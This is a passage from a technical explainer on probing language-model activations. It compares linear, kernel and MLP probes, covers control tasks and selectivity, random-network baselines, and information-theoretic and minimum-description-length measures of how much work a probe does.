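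The upper limit of 2/√κ on straight-line distance also holds only for round spheres. Hai and Li describe a spindle-shaped surface whose curvature is at least 0.995κ everywhere but whose tips are 3.138/√κ apart in a straight line. The curvature of a representation therefore doesn't determine how far apart two groups will be under a linear probe. For language models, Hai and Li treat curvature as a possible mechanism and draw no numerical conclusions from it, partly because their curvature estimate was off by up to 28% even on synthetic data.

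### The purity law

The second result applies when only a fraction α of the texts carries any signal. By the formula given earlier, the highest possible AUC is about 0.755 at α = 0.3 and 0.595 at α = 0.1, however well separated the groups are.

Under Hai and Li's assumptions no other classifier can do better, because ranking texts by the best linear score is the same as ranking them by the odds of a yes. Let v be that score, measured from the midpoint between the two groups. The odds are

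[α e^(v/2 − s²/8) + (1 − α)] / [α e^(−v/2 − s²/8) + (1 − α)]

where s is the distance between the groups in units of their spread. As v rises, the top of the fraction grows and the bottom shrinks, so the odds always rise with v. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no ranking beats the ranking by odds. A kernel or MLP probe can at best reproduce the order that a linear probe already gives.

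On synthetic data, the RBF and MLP probes stayed below the limit in all 12 combinations of α and s. The linear probe exceeded it once, by 0.016, which is within sampling error. The law was also fairly accurate on language models. For each of 24 pairs of a model and a demographic attribute, Hai and Li estimated s from texts that all carried the signal, then predicted the AUC at nine values of α. The median of the 24 average errors was 0.015, and the largest was 0.048.

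The limit assumes that the uninformative texts lie midway between the two groups. If they lie closer to one group, the odds may no longer rise steadily with v, and a nonlinear probe could gain a little. In a typical pair, the measured offset from the midpoint was less than half the distance from the midpoint to a group's centre, but in two of the 24 pairs it was larger than the full distance.

The uninformative texts also need labels unrelated to their content. Hai and Li ensured this by labelling them at random, but the texts still contained information about gender. A probe trained on sentences about men and women, then applied to sentences about people such as an unnamed nurse or mechanic, separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female jobs with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. When Hai and Li let the labels follow the stereotype more often than not, the AUC stayed above 0.6 even as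 α became small. On natural text, counting the sentences with explicit markers could therefore underestimate how much information a probe can use, in which case the limit of 0.755 would be too low.

### Seventy-two comparisons on bias data

Hai and Li also compared the probes directly on activations from the middle layer of six models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The labels were gender, race, religion and age, each reduced to two groups. Combining each model and label with three values of α (0.1, 0.3 and 1) gave 72 settings of 300 examples each. All the probes used the same grouped folds and five seeds.

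| | Linear | RBF | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median paired difference in AUC from linear | – | −0.068 | −0.015 |
| Settings with a gain above 0.005 | – | 0 of 72 | 4 of 72 |
| Settings where the probe detectably beat chance | 69 of 72 | 46 of 72 | 53 of 72 |

All four of the MLP's gains were at α = 0.3, and three were on BERT-base, where the linear probes had fallen furthest below the purity law's limit. The largest gain was 0.035, for religion. If the law holds, a linear probe could in principle reach the same limit as the MLP, so the gains would have to come from a better fit or from chance rather than from nonlinear information. Hai and Li report no test of the individual gains, so chance can't be ruled out.

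Hai and Li conclude that, at this sample size, the added variance of a nonlinear probe hurts more than its ability to capture nonlinear structure helps. This is convincing for their data. The case is stronger for weak signals than the number of examples suggests, because only 90 of the 300 sentences mentioned the attribute at α = 0.3, and only 30 did at α = 0.1. With 64 hidden units and BERT's 768 coordinates as input, the MLP had about 49,000 weights.

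The size of the loss is less certain. The probes shared the same splits, but each ran at one fixed setting, so the comparison didn't meet the standard for tuning. This probably hurt the RBF probe most. Its default bandwidth makes 2σ² roughly equal to the number of coordinates, as in the earlier kernel example, where activations from the same group and from different groups had almost identical similarities. A tuned bandwidth, or a projection onto fewer directions, might have closed some of the gap. The results also include no learning curve for the nonlinear probes, so they don't show whether the MLP would have caught up if trained on 3,000 examples.

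At α = 1, the linear probe had an AUC of 1.000 for every model and attribute, so these 24 settings, a third of the total, could not have shown any advantage of the nonlinear probe. The four gains were therefore among the 48 settings where a gain was possible.

The more important limit is the choice of concepts. Every informative sentence contained an explicit marker such as "man", "Muslim" or "elderly", and a linear probe could separate the two groups perfectly whenever the marker was present, so there was no nonlinear encoding to find. Even when Hai and Li had another model paraphrase the sentences, the linear AUC was at least 0.984. The study is good evidence that a nonlinear probe will not fix a weak result for a concept that is linearly encoded but rarely mentioned, but it does not test concepts like the country feature in BlueDot's puzzle, which only the nonlinear probes could decode.

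### Near-ties on truth and error detection

Similar comparisons for other concepts also mostly find small gaps. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trains probes on three models to detect hallucinated answers in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. The MLP had the higher AUC in ten of 18 conditions and the linear probe in the other eight, with a median difference of less than 0.002. The MLP's largest gain was 0.030, and its largest loss was for Mistral on Hinglish, where its AUC was 0.699 and the linear probe's was 0.893. Since an MLP can represent any linear probe, a loss that large suggests the MLP was poorly fitted. The near-ties are therefore better evidence than this loss that a hidden layer adds little for this concept.

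*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports an average MLP gain of 0.037 in detecting whether medical answers are true. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 conditions, and the researchers conclude that the MLP extracts no meaningful additional signal. The gain is small, but the overlap doesn't justify that conclusion, because two intervals can overlap even when one probe is consistently better on the same examples. Testing paired differences addresses this problem. The comparison may also have understated the MLP's gain, because the MLP had to use the layer that was best for the linear probe.

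A large gap can also be misleading. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), an MLP probe for an object's colour ranked the right answer in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but the same probe did at least as well with randomly shuffled labels (see "Control tasks and selectivity").

### Reading the pattern

No single result identifies its cause, but each leaves only a few candidates, and a further measurement can usually narrow them down.

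| Pattern | Possible causes | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Both probes fail | The activations lack the concept; too few texts carry it; there are too few examples; or the concept is at another layer or token | A planted signal of known size; a test on texts that all carry the concept; a scan over layers |
| Only the nonlinear probe succeeds | The concept lies on a curve or in clusters; the label combines several straight features; or the probe learned the task, memorised near-copies or used word cues | Linear probes with a changed target or for each feature; grouped splits; a word-based baseline with the same probe; random labels |
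| Both succeed equally | A linear probe can read the concept; or the task is so easy that both are at the ceiling | Harder or rarer examples; fewer labels |
| Both level off at the same score below perfect | Some inputs carry no signal; the labels contain errors; or noise limits every probe | Accuracy on the inputs known to carry the signal; the purity law's limit |
| The nonlinear probe trails, and the gap shrinks as data grows | It was overfitting; both probes may be reading the same linear information | More data, to see whether the curves meet or cross |
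| The nonlinear probe leads, and the gap shrinks as data grows | The linear probe was short of data or badly regularised; or both are approaching a ceiling | A retuned linear probe; harder examples |
| The nonlinear probe's lead grows with data | Small samples hid a nonlinear pattern; or the larger sample let the probe learn the task | Random labels; smaller probes; an intervention on the network |
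| The nonlinear probe trails at every size | Poor settings or a failed fit; a kernel that suits the data badly | A planted curve; more tuning; fewer coordinates |

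## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can succeed by memorising. If its training sentences contain the word "running" many times, nearly always as a verb, the probe can learn to recognise "running" from the activation and predict "verb", whether or not the network represents parts of speech. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the same words also appear in the held-out sentences. A control task measures how well the same probe can do by memorising alone.

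### A random label for every word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method for probes that label individual words. The control for part-of-speech tagging assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps in every sentence. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb and "ran" as a preposition. Hewitt and Liang drew from the same 45 tags as the real task, in proportion to how often each occurs, so that guessing works about equally well on both tasks.

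The researcher then trains a new copy of the probe on the random tags, with the same activations and settings. Grammatical information in the activations doesn't help, because a word's random tag doesn't depend on its context or on the tags of similar words. The probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. At best, it is right on every word that appeared in training and no better than guessing on the rest.

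The selectivity of a probe is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control, so the MLP's slightly higher accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly.

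Their other task was to find the word that each word depends on in the sentence. The control task randomly assigns each word one of three behaviours: it always depends on itself, on the first word of the sentence or on the last. They replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of activations x and x′ by xᵀAx′, where A is a learned matrix.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
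|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout.)

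On dependencies, the MLPs were 3.3 and 4.9 points more accurate than the bilinear probe but much less selective. The MLP with one hidden layer did better on random behaviours than on real dependencies, because remembering one of three behaviours per word is easier than remembering one of 45 part-of-speech tags, while predicting real dependencies is harder than predicting real tags. Selectivities from different tasks are therefore not comparable.

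Hewitt and Liang also looked at the probes' mistakes. The MLP was better than the linear probe at telling nouns from adjectives, but it often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. They suspect that the MLP itself combined a cue for plurals with a cue for proper names, which a linear probe is less able to do.

### Which settings helped

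Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the MLP's selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity on this task, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn what nouns have in common than to memorise thousands of separate words. On dependencies, training on fewer sentences lowered accuracy too much. Weight decay worked better, raising the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, though accuracy fell from 92.3 to 90.5.

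Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, but it didn't reliably make MLPs more selective. On parts of speech, moderate dropout lowered the two MLPs' selectivity to 4.1 and 3.4. It raised the linear probe's selectivity to 29.8 and the bilinear probe's to 16.7. Early stopping made little difference to part-of-speech probes but improved the MLPs on dependencies.

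The results are mixed partly because researchers usually choose these settings to narrow the gap between training and held-out accuracy. A probe that memorises words has no such gap if the same words occur in both sets.

With settings chosen for selectivity, the two-layer MLP was still the most accurate probe on dependencies, at 92.8 against 91.0 for the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. The evidence is modest, because these settings had reduced the MLP's lead from 4.9 points to 1.8, and the MLP was still 6.7 points better at memorising.

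### Control tasks on recent language models

Researchers still use the original control-task method for word-level labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gave every word in a part-of-speech dataset a fixed random tag. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) trained MLP probes on BERT and two versions of Sheared-Llama, and found that accuracy was much lower with control labels than with real ones on all five tasks.

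Many other studies shuffle the labels across examples instead. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for 13 language models on a task with three classes. Accuracy was 69% to 91% with the real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled ones, about the same as guessing (33.3%). The paper interprets the difference as a sign that the probe isn't just separating arbitrary classes. But no probe can predict freshly shuffled labels on held-out examples better than chance, so even an MLP with a billion weights would score about 33%. Shuffling is therefore a useful check on the procedure but provides no information about the probe's capacity.

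Labels attached to positions in a text need a different control. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied individual activations from a model's written reasoning into runs where the model had to answer immediately. They then used a linear probe to predict whether each copy had led to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so the probe could have scored well by detecting only how far into the reasoning an activation came from.

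They built two controls for this. One gives every position a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for words. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate and nothing else. Over 25 tasks, the mean AUCs were:

| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
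| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

For LLaMA, selectivity is 0.221 with random labels per position and 0.284 with shuffling within positions, although the probe and its real score are the same. The fixed random labels measure how well a probe can recognise individual positions. Shuffling within positions measures how much a probe gains from the success rates, which was the actual concern, and that gain is only about 0.05 above chance. The ranking of the two controls reverses on grade-school arithmetic, where LLaMA's selectivity was 0.219 with random labels and 0.199 with shuffling.

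In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained probes on networks that read strings of brackets, to predict how deeply nested each bracket was. For the control task, Jiang shuffled whole label sequences between strings, so the labels still rose and fell one step at a time and kept the usual depth at each position. Control accuracy stayed at about 24%, which is what position alone allows, while the real probes reached 100%. This rules out the possibility that the real probes had only learned the typical depth at each position.

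### What control accuracy measures

Accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as the probe, even though the labels are random and the network can't have encoded them. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) trained the same probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. On the copy, control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for the MLP and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe.

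The reason is that the probe must identify the word before it can recall the tag, and identifying the word is easier from some activations than from others. All the probes trained for a single pass through the data, so slower learning on the random activations may also explain part of the drop. Hewitt and Liang's results vary in the same way. Their linear probe's control accuracy, calculated by subtracting selectivity from accuracy, was 71.2 on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 on its second. It was higher, at 75.7, on a version of ELMo with untrained layers, perhaps because that version kept ELMo's trained word vectors.

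None of this contradicts Hewitt and Liang, who presented control tasks as a way to see how a probe and a representation work together. Selectivity is still informative for comparing two probes on the same activations, but comparing layers is riskier. The linear probe's selectivity rises from 26.0 on ELMo's first layer to 31.4 on the second, although its accuracy on the real task falls by 0.6 points, so the whole rise comes from memorising the control task less well. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity. They may be right, but selectivity would also rise if the second layer only made words harder to identify and added nothing about parts of speech.

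#### How the researcher builds the control

In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a probe predicts a vision-language model's answers to multiple-choice questions, and each question gets a random control answer from A to D with equal probability. The real answers are unevenly distributed, with 71 of 191 being A. A probe that always answered A would be right 37% of the time on the real task and about 25% on the control, for a selectivity of 12 points. The paper reports selectivity below 10 points at the position of interest and concludes that this position carries no information about the answer. The uneven labels don't weaken that conclusion, since they raise selectivity, but they would matter in a study meant to show that a position does carry information about the answer. Drawing control labels in the real proportions, as Hewitt and Liang did, avoids the problem.

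*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) changed the inputs and kept the labels. It probed AlphaZero, a game-playing network, for patterns of pieces in the board game Hex. For the control, it moved the contents of each cell to another cell according to a fixed random scheme, so each board kept its information but no longer made sense as a game position. On the raw board, a linear probe should do equally well with either version, because the scheme only reorders its inputs. Selectivity in later layers therefore measures how much more the network's processing helps the probe on sensible boards than on scrambled ones. This is useful to measure, but it has little to do with memorisation, so the two kinds of selectivity shouldn't be compared on the same scale.

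#### Low and high selectivity

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property, and low selectivity as leaving the question open.

The colour probes in *Steerable but Not Decodable* support the survey's claim about low selectivity. In all six models, these MLP probes ranked the right colour in their top ten words about as often with shuffled labels as with real ones. There are few common colours, so a probe can put nearly all of them in its top ten without reading the activation. Applying the model's own output matrix to its middle layers, which requires no training, ranked the right colour in the top ten up to 73% of the time. So at least some of the models do encode colour, but the probe test was too easy to show it. On a task with more varied answers, naming the category an object belongs to,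 the same kind of probe succeeded 44% to 94% of the time with real labels and 17% to 22% with shuffled ones.

High selectivity is weaker evidence than the survey suggests, particularly for nonlinear probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a word-level control is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. The paper also objects that the control gives "love" a single tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. If the control is meant to detect lookup tables, as a defender could argue, then it measures only a probe's memory and not its ability to learn a rule.

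XOR shows the difference. The two-unit MLP probe for subject–verb errors can compare the two number features even if the network never did. With so few units it would be bad at memorising random labels for thousands of words, so its selectivity would be high. For a label like this, a better control is to pair subjects and verbs from different sentences, as Lee and Kondor did. If the probe does just as well on those pairs, it could have made the comparison without the network's help. (For description length, an alternative that also counts the cost of learning a rule, see "Measuring how much of the work the probe does".)

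### Random labels for twelve months

Suppose a researcher wants a control for an MLP probe that detects whether a text's month is near a solstice. She randomly labels each month yes or no and keeps that label the same in every text. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible labellings. To succeed, a probe has to distinguish the months and memorize twelve labels.

If the months form tight clusters, evenly spaced around a flat circle, the control works as intended. A labelling with k separate runs of yes months needs a polynomial of degree k, so the number of labellings that each probe can read perfectly is:

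| Probe in the plane of the circle | Random labellings it can read | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 134 | 3% |
| Degree 2 | 1,124 | 27% |
| Degree 3 | 2,972 | 73% |
| Degree 4 | 3,962 | 97% |
| Degree 6 | 4,096 | 100% |

The concept "near a solstice" covers two runs of months, May to July and November to January. A degree-2 probe classifies every month correctly but fails on most random labellings, while a degree-6 probe can fit any labelling, so its selectivity is zero. As with ELMo, the smallest probe that can do the real task is the most selective. Control accuracy starts above 50%, because even if yes and no alternate around the year, the best linear probe gets seven of the twelve months right, or 58%.

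Now suppose she gives the probe all 4,096 coordinates of the activation. If the twelve cluster centres are affinely independent, even a linear probe can fit any of the 4,096 labellings of the clusters. If the clusters are also tight, linear, polynomial and MLP probes all have control accuracy close to 100% and selectivity close to zero.

If a researcher's MLP solves the control, shrinking it won't help, because the months are so well separated that her simplest probe solves the control too. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe couldn't solve the control on ELMo because the vocabulary contained thousands of words, far more than the probe could label arbitrarily. Here the control has only twelve values to label, too few to challenge any probe.

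Also running the control with a linear probe is therefore worthwhile. If the MLP solves random month labels and the linear probe doesn't, the hidden layer is adding capacity to memorise. If both solve them, the result mainly reflects the activations. She should also average over several random labellings, because a single one can happen to be easy.

Near-zero selectivity is still a useful warning here, because it means the probe could have solved the real task by learning twelve separate facts, without using the order of the months. To test whether the probe uses the order, she can train it on eleven months and test it on the remaining one. No probe can predict a random label for the held-out month better than chance. With the real labels, a quadratic or RBF probe can get June right if June's activations lie between those of May and July, which are both yes. The same holds for December, and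 for March and September, where the answer is no.

The other eight months lie next to a boundary, so a wrong answer on one of them would mean little. Guessing would get all four informative months right one time in sixteen. A stronger test trains a circular probe on eleven months and checks where it places the twelfth, since an angle can be wrong in many more ways than a yes-or-no answer.

### Shuffling by example, by value and by region

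Another control for a concept on a curve gives random labels to whole stretches of the curve. For the months, the researcher can rotate the real labels. Moving "near a solstice" forward by one month turns May to July into June to August, and November to January into December to February. There are six different versions, including the original, because rotating by six months restores the original labels. All six have the same number of runs, run lengths and share of yes months, so they are equally hard for the probe to fit.

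If the network encodes only the position around the year, a probe should read all six versions about equally well. Equal accuracy would mean that the activations contain the month's position, and that "near a solstice" is one of many things a probe can calculate from it. If the real version is clearly easier to read, the network may represent closeness to a solstice separately. With only five rotations, however, the real version would come first by luck one time in six. A concept with finer values, such as colour or the day of the year, allows more rotations. On an open curve such as release years, she can instead draw random boundaries that keep the number of stretches the same.

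The controls differ in what a probe can still use:

| Random labels go to | How a probe can beat chance on new texts | What the control helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each example | Only through an error, such as choosing the layer by its test score | A flawed procedure | Memorisation of values; rules that the probe learned |
| Each example, shuffled among those with the same value | By predicting the average label for each value | That the value alone explains the score | Other cues that vary within a value |
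| Each value, such as a word, month or position | By recognising the value and recalling its label | Memorisation of values, if control accuracy is low | Whether high control accuracy comes from the probe or from well-separated values |
| Each region of the curve | By reading the position along the curve | That the network favours this division of the curve, if the probe reads all divisions equally well | Where the curve came from |

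The error in the first row can be large. If a researcher tests probes on 32 layers with 100 balanced examples and reports the best layer's accuracy, random labels would give about 60% accuracy on average if the layers' errors were independent. She will see this only if she picks the best layer again using the shuffled labels.

Shuffling labels separately for each example can't reveal near-copies of a text in the training and test sets, because each copy gets its own random label. Giving all versions of a text the same random label can reveal them. If a probe then beats chance on an ordinary random split, it is recognising the texts.

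None of these shuffles isolates wording, which is another cue a probe can use. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a lexical control, a classifier trained on short strings of characters from the text without using the language model. As with any baseline, the classifier should be of the same kind as the probe.

### The random-network baseline

Control tasks change the labels but use the same network. Researchers can also use a random-network baseline, in which they keep the original labels and reset the network's weights to random values. They run the same inputs through the reset network and train the same probe on the new activations. Any success must come from the inputs, the architecture and the probe, because the reset network hasn't learned anything. The original Othello-GPT experiments included this baseline.

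Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran this baseline for five language tasks on GPT-2:

| Task | Linear, trained | MLP, trained | Linear, random | MLP, random | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.6 | 94.0 | 38.8 | 47.9 | 12.6 |
| Type of phrase | 71.3 | 82.1 | 42.7 | 45.2 | 35.7 |
| Type of named entity | 87.8 | 88.4 | 29.8 | 35.9 | 15.9 |
| Semantic role | 77.4 | 84.1 | 48.0 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
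| Coreference | 81.2 | 87.1 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

For named entities, the MLP beat the linear probe by 0.6 points on trained GPT-2 and by 6.1 on the random baseline, so its lead on GPT-2 can be explained without nonlinear encoding. For phrase types, it led by 10.8 points on GPT-2 and only 2.6 on the baseline, which is harder to attribute to the probe alone. The comparison isn't clean, because the MLP used a learned mixture of all the layers while the linear probe used only the last.

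The random-tag control helps explain the MLP's part-of-speech accuracy on the random network. That accuracy was 47.9% with real tags and 45.7% with random ones, so memorising words could account for nearly all of the MLP's success.

The two checks can disagree about which probe to trust. Li, Cotterell and Sachan also tried training a short list of vectors that is placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, 19.8 points, because it was the best at random tags. On the random network, it scored 13.1%, barely above always choosing the most common tag. They conclude that it learns little by itself. But the method works through the network's own layers, so resetting them damages the probe along with the representation. Its low score on a random network therefore doesn't show how much it could learn with a trained one.

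The researcher also has to decide how much of the model to reset. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, which tests what those layers had learned. In part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe's accuracy was 96.3% on the randomised version and 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Its selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 on the randomised version and 31.4 on the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied more on word identity when the layers were untrained.

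A random projection is not a substitute for a random network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* compresses the trained model's activations to 64 random combinations of their coordinates, and notes that this isn't a chance baseline because it keeps part of the original representation.

For curved concepts, what a random network preserves depends on the input. The names of the months are unrelated tokens, so random word vectors put them at twelve unordered points. A probe can still memorise labels for those points, but it should fail on held-out months. If it succeeds on held-out months in the trained network, training has put them in order. Photographs of a chair turning on the spot already trace a closed curve in pixel space, and a random network distorts that curve but keeps it continuous. A nonlinear probe could then read the chair's angle from an untrained network, even at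 held-out angles.

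## Measuring how much of the work the probe does

A control task can reveal that a probe memorises, but not that it has learned a rule the network never applied. Several measures try to detect both problems by measuring the resources a probe needs to reach its score. A serious counterargument is that these resources are irrelevant and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train.

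### The case for the most accurate probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* treats probing as an estimate of the mutual information between the activations and the concept:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label and R is the activation. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state the label without seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the average number needed after seeing it. For a balanced yes-or-no concept, H(T) is 1 bit.

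Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but every probe gives an upper limit. A probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. This exceeds H(T | R) by the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's, which is never negative. Therefore

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A better probe raises the right-hand side toward the true value, which it can't exceed except through sampling error. For English parts of speech, H(T) is 3.61 bits, so a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 shows that the activations hold at least 3.11 bits about the tag, and one with 0.23 shows at least 3.38. The researcher should therefore choose the probe with the lowest held-out cross-entropy, however large the probe is. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the concept or the probe learned the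 task, because a probe can only learn the task from activations that contain the information.

*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) ranks probes in this way but acknowledges a mismatch with its aim of finding which neurons encode a property. Two probes can give equally tight estimates but suggest that different neurons encode the property.

### No more information than the text

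*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* also shows that an activation can't hold more information about a concept than the text does, which undermines the whole exercise of probing. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because an activation is a function of the text, and no function of some data can hold more information about a label than the data do.

The activation also holds no less information than the sentence if every word in every context has a different activation, since one could then, in principle, look up an activation and recover its sentence. The paper considers this a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real vectors, though this ignores the limited precision of computer numbers. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well a sentence determines its parts of speech, which is a fact about language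 and not about the network.

Trained and untrained networks both generally give different texts different activations, so mutual information doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't depend on the shape of the representation. If a text names its month, the activations determine whether that month is near a solstice, regardless of whether the months lie on a circle, on a line or at scattered points.

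Real probes are imperfect, so the paper still compared them. For eleven languages, it trained 50 MLP probes on multilingual BERT and kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy. It did the same for fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The gain is the number of bits that BERT saves relative to fastText, shown here with its share of H(T):

| Language | Part of speech, BERT | Part of speech, fastText | Gain | Gain on dependency labels |
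|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |

BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It did better on dependency labels, which rely more on context, in all eleven, with the largest gain in English.

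The true gain in mutual information can't be negative, because the BERT activation identifies the word and the word determines its fastText vector, so the negative estimates must come from the probes. Recovering a word's identity from its BERT activation evidently takes more examples than the 37,769 training words in the Turkish data. These estimates partly measure how easily a probe learns from the activations, and the paper ends with a call for a proper definition of "ease of extraction".

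*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) accepts mutual information as the target but recommends comparing a probe with a randomised control instead of relying on its cross-entropy alone. It argues that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, is equivalent to randomising the representation.

### Information relative to a family of probes

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who can't. They therefore define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

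I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the family can achieve, and H_V(T) is the lowest that any probe in the family can achieve while ignoring the activation. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For linear regression with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information is R² times the variance of the target.

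Processing can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does. Every layer of a network could therefore do useful work, even though the data-processing inequality means that no layer can add mutual information.

A circle shows the difference. Suppose the time of year lies on a flat circle without noise, and the concept is "within 45° of a solstice", which covers half of the year. The mutual information is 1 bit. The usable information is:

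- 0 bits for linear probes with logistic probabilities. Moving half-way around the year reverses the sign of w · x but leaves the label unchanged, so w and −w fit equally well. Because the logistic loss is convex, their average, w = 0, is at least as good as either.
- 1 bit for quadratic probes. The score A cos 2θ has the right sign everywhere, and the cross-entropy approaches zero as A grows.
- 1 bit for a wide MLP probe, which can approximate the same score.

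(A straight boundary around one of the two arcs would be right 75% of the time, but the logistic probe would assign such a high probability to the wrong label on the other arc that its cross-entropy would suffer.) If the network now adds cos 2θ as a third coordinate, the usable information for a linear probe rises from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information stays the same. Usable information detects the step that made the concept easier to read, but it gives the quadratic probe and the MLP the same score.

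The definition assumes unlimited data. Xu and colleagues also bound the error of an estimate from N examples, with probability 1 − 2δ. The bound has two terms, and both typically shrink like 1/√N. One grows with the family's capacity. The other is 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N), where B limits the size of the log-probabilities. With B = 5, δ = 0.05 and 2,000 examples, the second term alone is 0.55 nats, or about 0.8 bits, so the bound is of little practical help for a 1-bit label at that sample size.

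Researchers can also calculate usable information for a single example. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this value is negative when a probe would have done better on that example by ignoring the input. They could use these values to find the months that a probe misreads.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes conditional probing, a 2021 variant that addresses the problem behind BERT's negative gains. The researcher trains one probe on a word's embedding and another on the embedding joined to a deeper layer's activation. The difference in their cross-entropy measures what the deeper layer adds. If the second probe were trained on the activation alone, a layer that added context but blurred the word's identity could appear to have lost information. Conditional probing showed that deeper layers of ELMo and RoBERTa add more than probing them alone had suggested.

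### Sending the labels in as few bits as possible

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) score a probe partly by how much it has to learn. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. If both had the same trained probe, sending a label would take −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigns to that label. This is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9, 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so a fair count must include the bits needed to convey it.

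Online coding includes that cost without sending any weights. The sender and receiver agree in advance on the probe's architecture, training procedure and random seed, and then proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels.
2. Both sides train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block.
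4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until no labels are left.

A probe that learns quickly saves bits early. With 800 texts and the solstice concept, the costs in bits might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has seen | Linear | Quadratic | Wide MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 51–100 | 50 | 55 | 25 | 50 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 105 | 30 | 80 |
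| 201–400 | 200 | 204 | 30 | 80 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 404 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | | 818 | 175 | 320 |

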